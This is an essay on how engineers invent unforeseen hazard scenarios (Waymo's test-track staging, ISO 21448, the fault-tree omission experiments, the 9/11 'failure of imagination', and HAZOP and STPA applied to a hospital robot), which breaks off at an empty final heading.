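# Inventing unforeseen hazard scenarios to test safety systems, and whether the skill can be taught to people and machines

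## What is an unanticipated hazard scenario, and what is it for?

An unanticipated hazard scenario is a sequence of events that could happen, could hurt someone, and is missing from a system's safety analysis. Engineers who work on chemical plants, vehicles, robots and AI models invent such scenarios. They describe or stage a situation that nobody has yet met, see how the system responds, and change the design if it responds badly. If they waited for the situation to arise on its own, someone might get hurt the first time.

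Google's self-driving car project, now the company Waymo, described this practice in *How do we prepare for rare and odd situations on the road?* (September 2015). Its cars had by then covered the equivalent of over 90 years of typical American adult driving, but the engineers acknowledged that a million miles or more of testing would not show them everything that might happen. So they set up a special team to "dream up rare and diabolical situations" and try them on a test track.

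The team started with things its members had seen as test drivers or on their own commutes, then brainstormed ways to make them weirder and harder. Trained staff acted the situation out on the private track. In the post's example, a person comes out of a portable toilet at the side of the road. The actor stepped out slowly in some runs and sprang out in others, and the staff varied the car's position, distance and speed. If the car did something unexpected, engineers investigated and adjusted the software. Finally, they moved the scene into a simulator and changed details such as the pedestrian's height or angle into the traffic, which gave them hundreds or thousands of versions of one staged event. The post doesn't report how many faults the team found, so it is better evidence of how the testing is done than of how effective it is.

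### The vocabulary

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm if other circumstances combine with it. The shut door of the portable toilet is a hazard because it hides a person who may step into the road, and harm follows only if a car is close and does not react in time. Car engineers often use the word more narrowly. The main international standard on the problem is ISO 21448, whose 2021 draft, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm that comes from the system's own hazardous behaviour. By that definition, the hazard would be the car's failure to brake. The standard's definitions are also circular, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), because "hazard" and "hazardous behaviour" are each defined in terms of the other. The wider definition avoids this circularity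 and suits a chemical plant as well as a car.

A safety system is the equipment, software, people and rules that should keep a hazard from causing harm. The people are easy to forget. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but a car occasionally requests confirmation before it moves. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some of the delayed cars added to the congestion. The driving software could handle a dead signal, but there wasn't enough capacity to respond to all the requests promptly.

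A scenario is a described sequence of events and conditions that a system might face. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, uses three levels of detail. A functional scenario is described in words, such as "a person leaves a portable toilet and enters the road". A logical scenario turns the words into parameters with ranges, such as the person's height and the car's speed. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter. A description's scenario space is everything it can express. Zhang and colleagues assume that a logical scenario always has a smaller space than the functional scenario it came from, because nobody can list every parameter that matters.

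An automated system's operational design domain is the set of stated conditions in which it should work, such as certain streets in certain weather. Makers can change these conditions. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and carried on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, records that Waymo narrowed the approved conditions that same day to keep its cars away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding. This was an interim remedy while the company worked on a permanent fix. Even so, a specification may not capture every scenario that can occur within the domain, as Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) point out in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*.

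An edge case is a rare situation at or near the limits of the conditions a system was designed for, and it may or may not be dangerous. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* instead applies the term to anything under-represented in the data from which a self-driving car's software learned, however common it is on the street. School buses show the difference. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its driving software because, in certain circumstances, cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). School buses are common in traffic, so a team that looked only for rare situations would miss this problem.

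A triggering condition is the specific circumstance that makes a system behave unsafely although nothing in it has broken. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions* (2024) describes a car that follows the vehicle ahead using a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. This does not matter most of the time, but when the triggering condition occurs, a slower vehicle ahead on a curve, the radar detects that vehicle late. Late detection does not necessarily cause harm. Zhang and colleagues note that later stages of the software can repair an error (object tracking, for instance, can bridge a single camera frame lost to glare), and that an unrepaired error hurts someone only in some situations, such as driving close behind another car on a highway.

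### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the published version of ISO 21448, exists because of triggering conditions. It covers vehicles that have no electrical or electronic faults but can still behave dangerously, for example because they fail to perceive their surroundings correctly. An older series, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic parts and assumes that the function itself is safe. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know of them and whether they make the vehicle behave hazardously.

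| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) summarise what the standard then requires in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic*. In area 2, engineers evaluate the risk of the scenarios they know and modify the function until that risk is acceptable. They cannot do this for scenarios they have not thought of, so for area 3 they must show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One severe scenario in area 3 can pose more risk than many trivial ones.

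Invention is useful for finding scenarios in area 3, because engineers can repair a weakness, or close a road to the cars, only once they know about the problem. Scenarios in area 2 have already been identified, and missing one in area 4 does no harm. Inventing a scenario that belongs in area 3 moves it into area 2, where engineers can start working on it. This doesn't show how many others remain, so the standard also calls for the statistics.

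Driving more miles also shrinks area 3, but slowly. Koopman compares learning about severe crashes this way to learning about a lottery from a million purchased tickets. The odds of the grand prize he has in mind are 1 in 292 million, so the sample will almost certainly lack the prize people care about. He expects dangers on the road to have a heavy tail, meaning a huge number of events that are each too rare to show up in the data but whose combined risk is too large to ignore. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) treats gaps in the requirements as inevitable for this reason, and calls for makers to manage them for as long as the vehicle is in use. Koopman doubts that anyone will catch all the rare events, and considers it an open question whether companies can catch enough of them for the public to accept the rest.

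### Three demands on an invented scenario

An invented scenario has to be new to the existing analysis, possible, and able to cause harm. Each missing condition makes the test go wrong in a different way.

A hazard scenario is always unanticipated relative to somebody's analysis, and rarity is a poor guide to whether that analysis missed it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) gives the example of the 1987 stock market crash, a very rare event that a few people foresaw and almost everybody else did not. Suppose that in the autumn of 2025 a tester at Waymo had proposed a scenario in which one traffic light loses power. This can happen and can kill, but the company had already designed for it, so the car would have passed and everyone would have felt a little safer for no reason. A more useful scenario would have been all of a city's traffic lights losing power at once, with a whole fleet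 of cars needing help in the same few hours.

An impossible scenario can do harm. Some simulators accept any number, so a tester could have the pedestrian burst out of the portable toilet at 80 km/h, and the car would hit him every time. Engineers who took that result seriously might make the car brake hard for every roadside door, and then other drivers would run into the back of it. But people are also quick to call real situations impossible. Koopman mentions a stop sign that tells drivers to yield to crossing jet fighters, which he has seen at runway crossings on naval air stations.

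An unanticipated hazard scenario must be able to lead to harm, a requirement that people who love the bizarre tend to neglect. Engage Web's *Duck duck Google search giant reveals road hazards* retells an incident from Google's report for August 2015, in which one of the cars had to avoid an elderly woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck in the middle of the road. Probably no analysis included this scene, yet it plainly can happen. Google said the car doesn't need to be taught about ducks, because it can detect an unfamiliar object and another road user and react to both. If that is right, the scene belongs in area 4, and a team that spent a day staging it would find no hazard.

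### Variation, recombination and extension

Invented scenarios also differ in how far they depart from the description that engineers already have.

Variation means changing values inside an existing description. The simulator runs of 2015 were variations that kept the same toilet and road but used a taller pedestrian or a different angle. Reichenbächer and colleagues report that one of the standard's methods for evaluating unknown scenarios is to vary the relevant parameters, systematically or at random.

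Recombination means joining known elements that nobody had put together. Portable toilets often stand next to roadworks, so the person who steps out of one could be the worker who directs the traffic, still carrying a hand-held stop sign. Any decent set of training data will include pedestrians and stop signs, but Koopman explains why the combination is harder to handle than either alone. If someone is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross, and go. If a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it to "slow". Real failures also combine familiar elements, such as hand signals and a blocked view. One of two recalls that Waymo announced in November 2026 followed a collision in which a car was obeying an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to The Straits Times'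 *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Extension means adding an element or relation that the description lacked but that real-world constraints allow. In the 2015 test, the toilet cabin was just scenery that people came out of. An extension could have a gust of wind blow the cabin over into the lane with a person still inside. No setting of height, angle or speed will produce that scene, because it requires wind that acts on roadside objects and a cabin that can hold a person. A car might reasonably hit an empty plastic cabin rather than swerve into oncoming traffic, but doing so would be terrible with someone inside.

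The research literature makes nearly the same distinction. Zhang and colleagues trace an unknown critical scenario to either an unknown combination of known factors or an unknown factor. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) illustrates the unknown factor with a toy universe in which everyone believes there are two planets. All past observations fit this model until the planets move in a way that contradicts it, because there is a third planet.

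During the San Francisco blackout, some robotaxis blocked others, so clearing the jam could mean freeing particular cars first, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. That is difficult for an approach that treats each car as independent. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that a company that mishandles a blackout should have to prove it can handle an earthquake. An earthquake might well add problems that the blackout lacked, such as a broken data link between the cars and the people who answer their requests.

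Whether a scenario counts as an extension depends on the description it started from. If the 2015 team had already listed wind and movable objects among its parameters, the toppled cabin would have been a recombination. Anyone who credits a person or a program with an extension therefore has to show the earlier description and what it lacked.

The three tasks differ greatly in difficulty for a computer. Once people have fixed the parameters and their ranges, it can run thousands of variations, and the right answer usually stays the same, since a car should avoid a tall pedestrian just as it avoids a short one. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) separates unknown examples of this sort, whose correct labels follow automatically from known ones, from all other unknowns, for which it describes the remedy as much less clear. A computer can also recombine a list of elements,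 though there are soon more combinations than anyone can test. Extension requires something that is not on the list. Human teams can use aids such as guide words (prompts like "reverse" or "other than") to find it, and Waymo now generates test scenes with a world model, an AI system that simulates how a scene would look and change. It is much harder to say whether a machine could start from a description that doesn't mention wind and come up with the toppled cabin by itself, and whether machines can invent unforeseen hazards depends mainly on that.

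## Why do experts leave hazards out?

It is hard to tell from a list of hazards what is missing. In the 1970s three psychologists measured this difficulty using the example of a car that won't start.

### The fault tree experiments

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with an unwanted event and branches into the ways it could happen. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the risk of events such as a release from a nuclear waste store, and the estimate depends on which branches they thought to draw. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when branches are missing.

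Their full tree had six named branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch was labeled "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 trips that started late because the car wouldn't start, and divided the 100 among the branches. One group of students saw the full tree, while two smaller groups saw trees missing three of the named branches. The researchers told everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

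Removing a branch from a diagram doesn't make cars any more reliable, so the missing branches' share should have moved to "all other problems". Figures in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later account by the same researchers, show that most of it didn't. The "total neglect" column below, calculated from the full-tree answers, gives the result if people had ignored the missing causes entirely and scaled up everything else in proportion.

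| Who judged | Branches removed | "All other", full tree | Total neglect | "All other", pruned tree | Correct transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group of students came very close to total neglect. For instance, they raised the battery's share from 26.4% to 43.2%, although nothing in the diagram suggested that batteries were less reliable.

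The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh. The mechanics gave "all other" more than twice the figure expected if they had ignored the omissions entirely, which closed about a third of the gap to the correct figure. Still, on a subject they dealt with every working day, they gave that branch only about half of what they should have. The size of their advantage over lay people is also uncertain, because only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one.

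The "correct" figures come from other participants' guesses, not from repair records. So the experiment shows that people's judgments depend on how the diagram is drawn, but not whether those judgments about cars were right.

A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree gave lower estimates of the overall likelihood of starting failures, from all causes, than people who saw the full tree. Leaving a hazard out of a safety analysis can therefore also make the whole system look safer. According to *Advanced Decision Technology Program* (1977), a progress report by Decisions and Designs, Inc. on the US defence research that included this work, adding detail to the branches made little difference, but splitting one branch into two made that subsystem seem more important.

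### Is memory to blame?

The usual explanation is availability, the habit of judging an event likely if examples of it come easily to mind. People can easily think of particular faults under "battery" but hardly any under "all other problems". In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) compared availability with two other explanations. One was ambiguity, because the boundaries between branches are loose and someone might file a faulty starter motor under the battery. The other was credibility, because participants might reasonably assume that an official-looking diagram included the important causes. To separate the explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied the cover story's credibility and, separately, observed people generating causes of the fault.

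Which explanation is right matters outside the laboratory. Availability would affect both the engineers who draw the tree and the people who review it. If credibility alone explained the results, the experiments would be a warning for reviewers but would provide little evidence about the engineers.

Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo had already argued in a 1988 study of professionals' judgment that availability explained the bias. They reduced it by having people add further causes to the tree before assigning any shares.

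Later experiments suggest that whether extending the tree helps depends on who does it. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who listed fewer reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a larger share than people who listed more. The longer list felt harder to produce, and people took the difficulty as a sign that there wasn't much left to find. This applied mainly to those who knew little about the subject. People who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled and were less biased to begin with, though they still didn't correct fully. So writing a long list might backfire for a novice but should help an engineer.

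The 1977 progress report describes work by Beyth-Marom and Fischhoff in which people estimated the size of a category. Listing every instance they could remember improved their estimates in one task but had no effect in another. Decisions and Designs, Inc. warned that using this exercise where it doesn't work may make people more confident without improving their performance.

Even a perfect correction would only make the estimate for "all other problems" accurate. A mechanic who puts it at 44% knows that the diagram leaves out a lot, but the starter motor is still missing from it.

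### What kinds of hazard go missing?

Slovic and colleagues collected cases in which experts had overlooked or misjudged a route to disaster, and few of the cases involved a part that nobody had listed. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five supposedly independent emergency systems for cooling the reactor core, but their electrical cables were not physically separated, and a single fire damaged all five. The designers of the DC-10 airliner didn't realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. Dams and levees made floods rarer, but people felt safe and built on the flood plain, so the average yearly loss rose. In each of these examples, analysts missed a connection between familiar parts, or between the system and the people around it.

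In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) tried to measure how much formal methods would miss. They collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and another 18 from the FACTS data bank. They treated the contributing factors named in these descriptions as a sample of the real causes of accidents. Evaluators then judged whether a given method would have identified each factor if a team had applied that method to the whole plant.

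They considered four methods. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words to each part of a process. Failure mode and effect analysis (FMEA) examines how each component could fail. Action error analysis does something similar for the steps operators carry out, and the management oversight and risk tree covers failings in how an organisation runs its plant.

The evaluators judged that the methods would have found 55% of the contributors overall. The figure was 66% for physical causes, 49% for human ones, and 33% for those in management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the state of the process were the hardest to find. The evaluators expected the methods to cover management factors mostly in general terms. For example, an analysis might list poor communication as a hazard without identifying the particular message that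 the night shift would fail to get.

The 0.55 is the share of hazards that Suokas and Pyy's evaluators thought the methods would have found, not the share that safety teams actually find. The evaluators already had the accident descriptions, which probably pushed the figure up, because a maintenance error looks much easier to foresee once you've read what it led to. There may also be a bias the other way. If the plants had already fixed their more obvious hazards, the accidents that still happened would have come disproportionately from the obscure ones. I therefore trust the ordering, from physical causes down to management, more than any of the four numbers.

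In a 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas examined real analyses, including some that analysts had made independently of the same object. The analyses produced a lot of useful information but had obvious gaps. Suokas attributed many of the gaps to the way the methods search, which is closer to a rule of thumb than to an algorithm, so a team can follow the procedure faithfully and still not cover everything. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, asks whether analysts have thought of everything and, if so, how they know. *Ontological Analysis* (Ladkin, 2005) points out that HAZOP and FMEA give analysts no way to answer these questions.

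### Requisite imagination

If the method can't guarantee that a team has thought of everything, much depends on the people who use it. They need what Westrum (1993), in *Cultures with Requisite Imagination*, called "requisite imagination", the ability to picture the important aspects of the future that a designer is planning for, above all what might go wrong. Westrum later developed the idea with Anthony Adamski.

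According to *Expecting the unexpected* (2014), most organisations build their training and procedures around threats they know. They rarely explore scenarios that change a critical assumption, combine several failures, or show slightly different symptoms from the usual ones. The article recommends playing "what if" with the organisation's existing model of risk. It also recommends keeping checklists, which stop manageable situations from getting out of hand, and adding a second culture that takes over at early signs that something is going wrong.

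This is sensible advice, but it can easily become circular as an explanation of accidents. After any surprise, one can say that the people involved lacked the imagination they needed, with the surprise itself as the only evidence. To test the idea, we need a case with records of what people had imagined beforehand.

### A failure of imagination?

The attacks of 11 September 2001 are such a case. The US commission that investigated them concluded that the most important failure was one of imagination (quoted in OnTheIssues' *The 9/11 Commission Report*, 2004). But the commission's chapter on this failure, *Foresight-and Hindsight*, contains much evidence that officials had imagined something very similar.

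In 1998 Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. The Pentagon's representatives said they could send up fighters, but would need rules of engagement from the president and had no mechanism for getting them. The exercise ended without a clear resolution. In August 1999 intelligence analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the ways in which Osama bin Laden's network might take a plane, but judged it unlikely. While planning an exercise mainly about a war in Korea, staff at NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, considered including a scenario in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. They dropped the idea early on, partly because it distracted from the main subject and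 partly because it seemed too unrealistic.

People had thought of a suicide hijacking before 9/11, and the 9/11 Commission describes the possibility as "imaginable, and imagined". Since Pearl Harbor, intelligence analysts had developed a routine for avoiding surprise attacks, in which they worked out how an attack might happen, identified signs that would give it away, looked for those signs and prepared defences. The commission found that the agencies had not regularly applied this routine to al Qaeda, except for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It believed that an analysis from the attackers' side would soon have shown that their main difficulty was finding someone willing to die who could fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been an obvious sign to watch for. In July 2001 an FBI report mentioned possible terrorist interest in flight training in Arizona,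 but the warning system was not set up to pick up that sort of information.

This is persuasive, but the commission wrote it knowing how the plot had worked. In 1977, Decisions and Designs, Inc. reported on experiments in which people exaggerated how predictable past events had been, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. Once people knew the outcome, they found it virtually impossible to recover their earlier uncertainty. The commission was aware of this problem and quoted the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's remark about Pearl Harbor that a signal is always clear after the event. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands of warnings, or more. Acting on all of them would have left an agency little time for other work.

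The FAA's analysts thought a suicide hijacking unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to negotiate for the release of prisoners such as Omar Abdel Rahman. This reasoning assumed that hijackers want to negotiate. The analysts had imagined the event but not attackers for whom it made sense, even though terrorists had already used truck bombs in suicide attacks. The idea of requisite imagination still applies in a narrower sense, because people can describe a scenario and still dismiss it based on an assumption they haven't thought to question.

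### The engineers' dispute of 2019

R. G. Newbury blamed a lack of imagination in a September 2019 discussion on the Risks Forum, an online digest about the dangers of computer systems. The discussion was about trains that were sensitive to the frequency of their power supply. Newbury argued that experts wrongly believe nothing can go wrong beyond what they have considered, and that designers should instead tell many people who do the job every day that some part has just failed, then ask them what could happen next.

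Ladkin (2019), in *"Lack of Imagination" greatest problem with hazard analysis*, passed this on to a mailing list for safety specialists. Ladkin complained that Newbury had offered no solution to the supposed lack of imagination, and wondered aloud about micro-doses of LSD. The complaint was unfair, because asking the people who do the work is a solution of sorts. It might also help with the maintenance errors that Suokas and Pyy's evaluators found hard to catch.

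The replies offered other explanations. Schaefer argued that deciding what a system must do is a political matter as well as a technical one. People who already have a solution in mind can define what counts as a hazard, or what belongs to the system at all, and some requirements are expensive to meet. Morgan blamed incomplete requirements and preferred to have a computer generate unlikely scenarios at random, a method that had long exposed hidden bugs in compilers. Morgan also recalled a colleague called Fay, who first tested any program with its input files missing, then with the files present but empty, and regularly crashed other people's programs. Jones noted that if lack of imagination is the biggest remaining problem, this could mean that analysts are thinking too narrowly, or just that they have already found all the easy hazards.

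The exchange doesn't settle how often each explanation applies, because nobody in it had data. But the explanations are compatible. Fay's colleagues apparently hadn't thought of an empty file, while an engineer may leave out a hazard they are well aware of because their manager has ruled it out of scope.

Ladkin doesn't think that gaps are inevitable, either. In an earlier discussion, *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, Ladkin (2016) called it odd to say that completeness is impossible, because any decent method comes with a test of relative completeness. Such a test is relative to the team's description of the system, so a team can check that it has applied every guide word to every pipe on a drawing and still miss a pipe that isn't on the drawing.

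### Three different failures

It helps to separate three things that "failure of imagination" tends to run together.

Experts sometimes leave out a hazard because nobody thought of it. The fault tree experiments show how such an omission can go unnoticed, and the shared cable route at Browns Ferry looks like an example. A team with guide words, a colleague like Fay or a random generator can address this problem directly by inventing scenarios.

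Sometimes people think of a hazard and dismiss it, as the FAA's analysts did. When the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed the engineers' certainty that they had solved the many serious problems that came up during construction. Slovic and colleagues add that engineers typically didn't calculate the probability of failure for a new dam, although about 1 in 300 failed when the reservoir first filled. More scenarios would not have helped here, and a longer list might make each item easier to dismiss. A reason to take the scenario seriously could help, such as a failure rate from similar systems or a test that the system visibly fails. But dismissal is often correct. Most of the warnings that reached Clarke's office presumably came to nothing, and a team that never dismissed anything could never finish a design.

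Sometimes people accept that a hazard is real and still don't act. Clarke's 1998 exercise showed officials from the agencies concerned that there was no mechanism for getting rules of engagement, but it ended without resolving the problem. The 9/11 Commission observed that government agencies often assume that fixing a glaring weakness would be too costly, controversial or disruptive. *Disasters are Rarely Failures of Knowledge*, a note from the risk consultancy Primatech, argues that many catastrophic risks were known in advance but decision-makers failed to act on them. Acting on a known hazard requires money, authority and someone responsible for fixing it.

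After an accident, it can be hard to tell which of the three occurred. Hindsight makes a hazard that nobody thought of look like one that somebody must have ignored, and people who did dismiss it have a motive to forget discussing it. The FAA's paper is useful because it is dated and gives the analysts' reasons. A safety team that records the scenarios it rejects, and why, leaves the same kind of evidence and lets a later reviewer notice when one of those reasons is no longer true.

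## How do teams invent hazard scenarios on purpose?

Safety engineers have several procedures for coming up with hazard scenarios, including the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), free "what if" questioning, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). A made-up example shows how they differ.

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry linen and medicines between wards. One of the robot's functions is to stop for a person in a corridor. The engineers' description of this function contains only these elements:

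- a robot with brakes, a load of up to 50 kg, a top speed of 1 metre per second, and a laser scanner that detects legs at shin height
- a flat, dry corridor with automatic double doors
- one person, who stands still or walks in any direction at up to 2 metres per second
- a "continue" button on the robot, which staff can press to send it on its way

The robot should stop before it reaches a person in its path, and stay where it is until the path is clear.

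One can use this list to sort a team's scenarios into variations (such as a heavier load), recombinations of listed elements, and extensions, which add something that isn't on the list.

### HAZOP

Chemical engineers began using HAZOP around 1970, and Primatech describes it as the most common way to analyse the hazards of a chemical process. The team divides the plant into nodes, usually vessels and sections of pipe. For each node, it states the design intent, or what the designers want to happen there, and picks the parameters that express it, such as flow and pressure. It then combines guide words with each parameter to produce deviations. For instance, combining "reverse" with "flow" gives liquid running backwards through the pipe. The team brainstorms causes for each deviation, works out the consequences, notes the existing safeguards, and recommends others if those look too weak.

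Beginners often confuse a deviation with its cause or its consequence. In one of Primatech's examples, a maintenance worker replaces a check valve, which lets fluid through in only one direction. Applying "reverse" to this step gives the deviation, a valve fitted backwards. "Improper maintenance" is its cause and an obstructed pipe is its consequence, so a team that writes down only "improper maintenance" has not identified the backwards valve.

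For the hospital robot, the node can be the function of stopping for a person. The guide words below are standard, and a team might use them to invent scenarios like these.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible scenario | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The robot doesn't stop | A sheet slips off the load and hangs over the scanner. The software ignores anything that close, because it is normally part of the robot. | Recombination |
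| More | It stops too hard | The robot brakes from top speed with a full load, and a crate slides off onto the person. | Variation |
| Less | It slows down, but not enough | A person walks quickly towards a fully loaded robot, which needs more distance to stop than it has. | Variation |
| Part of | It stops but doesn't stay stopped | A person stands still for so long that the software reclassifies them as furniture, and the robot tries to squeeze past. | Variation |
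| Reverse | It sets off when it should stay put | A member of staff behind the robot presses "continue" without seeing the person in front. | Recombination |
| Late | It stops too late | The double doors open and a person walks out right in front of the robot. | Recombination |
| As well as | It stops, and something else happens too | The robot stops for a person and blocks the way for staff who are rushing a patient to surgery on a bed. | Extension |
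| Other than | Something quite different happens | An unsteady patient grabs the side of the robot for support. Nobody is in its path, so it drives on and pulls the patient over. | Extension |

A guide word suggests a deviation, but the team has to think of the cause. For example, "no" suggests a robot that doesn't stop, but not why it doesn't. To think of the sheet over the scanner, it helps to know how the software treats close objects. Someone who didn't know would assume that a covered scanner detects an obstacle and halts the robot, and would move on to the next word.

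The guide word doesn't determine the kind of scenario either. A team could have responded to "no" with a variation or to "late" with an extension.

### "What if" questions

A free "what if" session has no guide words. People look at the robot's task and ask whatever occurs to them, and the team then discusses consequences and safeguards much as it would in a HAZOP. "What if the person is walking towards the robot?" leads to a variation. "What if someone presses 'continue' while the doors are closing?" leads to a recombination of the button and the doors. "What if the cleaner has just mopped the floor?" leads to an extension, since the description has no cleaner and no water. The robot would detect the person and brake in time, but then slide into them. (In a premortem, a relative of this exercise, the team assumes that its plan has already failed and lists the reasons.)

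The advantage is that questions can come straight from experience. A porter who has slipped on a wet floor can mention it immediately, without starting from the words "less" and "deceleration". But the session ends when people run out of questions, and nobody knows which functions they forgot to ask about. Some teams therefore work through a list of categories. The blog post *Preliminary Hazard Analysis* suggests sources of risk such as raw materials, the environment, equipment and human factors.

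### STPA

STPA is a newer method, aimed at accidents in which every part works as its designers specified. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The lander's software had to shut off the descent engines when sensors on the legs signalled touchdown. But the legs also set off these sensors when they unfolded, so the software shut off the engines while the lander was still 40 metres above the surface.

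An STPA team works through four steps.

1. It lists the losses that the people with a stake in the system won't accept, and then the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Designers must have some control over a hazard, so at a nuclear plant a release of radioactive material counts as one but the direction of the wind doesn't. For the robot, the loss is an injury and the hazard is that the robot gets too close to a person.
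2. It draws the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, the commands they send and the feedback they receive. Staff control the robot's software through the "continue" button. The software controls the wheels and brakes, and the scanner provides feedback on the distance to the nearest obstacle.
3. It looks for unsafe control actions. A command can be dangerous because it is missing, because a controller gives it at all, because it comes too early, too late or out of order, or because it stops too soon or lasts too long. The team must also state the context. Engineers would never include a command that was always dangerous, so the danger has to lie in when the controller gives it.
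4. It writes loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would act in this way, or why a correct command might have no effect.

In the hospital, one result could be:

**Unsafe control action:** The robot's software releases the brakes too soon, while part of a person is still in the robot's path.

In one loss scenario, a nurse steps in front of the robot, and it stops. The nurse then moves to one side and leans across the front to lift a box off the load. The nurse's legs are now outside the scanner's field of view, and the head and arms are above it, so the scanner detects no obstacle. The software releases the brakes, and the robot drives into the nurse.

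This is a recombination, because the person, the load and the scanner were all in the description. It follows the same pattern as the Mars accident, which Thomas (2024) explains in *STPA Introduction*. Misleading feedback gives the controller a false picture of the situation, and the controller then issues a command that would be right if the picture were true. Leveson and Thomas call the controller's picture of the situation its process model.

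The second half of step 4 can lead the team back to the wet floor, where the software commands the brakes at the right moment but the wheels lock and the robot slides. This scenario is still an extension, and someone on the team has to think of water.

### What the structure buys

A structured procedure helps mainly by making the team consider every function, including the boring ones. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) reports three projects in which analysts applied guide words to diagrams of a robot's tasks. The diagrams were in UML, a standard notation.

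One of the robots helps frail people to stand up, walk and sit down. One condition for standing up is that the battery holds enough charge to lift the patient and later help them sit down again. Applying "no" to this condition gives a scenario in which the robot starts the lift with too little charge and stops partway, so the patient may fall. The analyst recommended working out the robot's worst-case power consumption beforehand. A brainstorming group could easily have discussed more dramatic failures and never considered the battery.

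For this robot, the analyst considered 993 deviations in the task descriptions and in the sequences of messages between robot and user, and could give a concrete meaning to 297. The project's final list had 16 hazards. A workshop between a safety analyst and robotics experts had found only six of these and had missed the danger that the robot would get in the way of medical staff in an emergency.

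Guiochet's laboratory had devised the method and trained the analyst, so this was not a controlled comparison. The guide words also may not explain the whole difference. Guiochet gives some of the credit to the diagrams, which set out every way of using the robot before anyone applied a guide word. Still, each of the three studies took less than half a month of one person's work.

Leveson and Thomas make a stronger claim for STPA, that its four categories of unsafe control action are provably complete. The claim covers the ways a command can be wrong but not the contexts that make it wrong. A team can check the brake command against all four categories and never think of a nurse who leans over the load.

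Leveson and Thomas also write that, in every comparison, people using STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found, plus many more, often involving software. For some of these comparisons, they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. Independent comparisons would be more convincing, since Leveson and Thomas are promoting the method.

Guiochet thinks STPA is a poor fit for robots that work closely with people, because it represents users as controllers. In the hospital example, the nurse controls the robot when pressing the button but is an obstacle when leaning across it. A diagram that shows the nurse only as a controller makes the accident harder to see.

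New practitioners may also get stuck on the last step of STPA, writing loss scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out a more formal procedure for this step, partly to help them and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

### What isn't on the drawing

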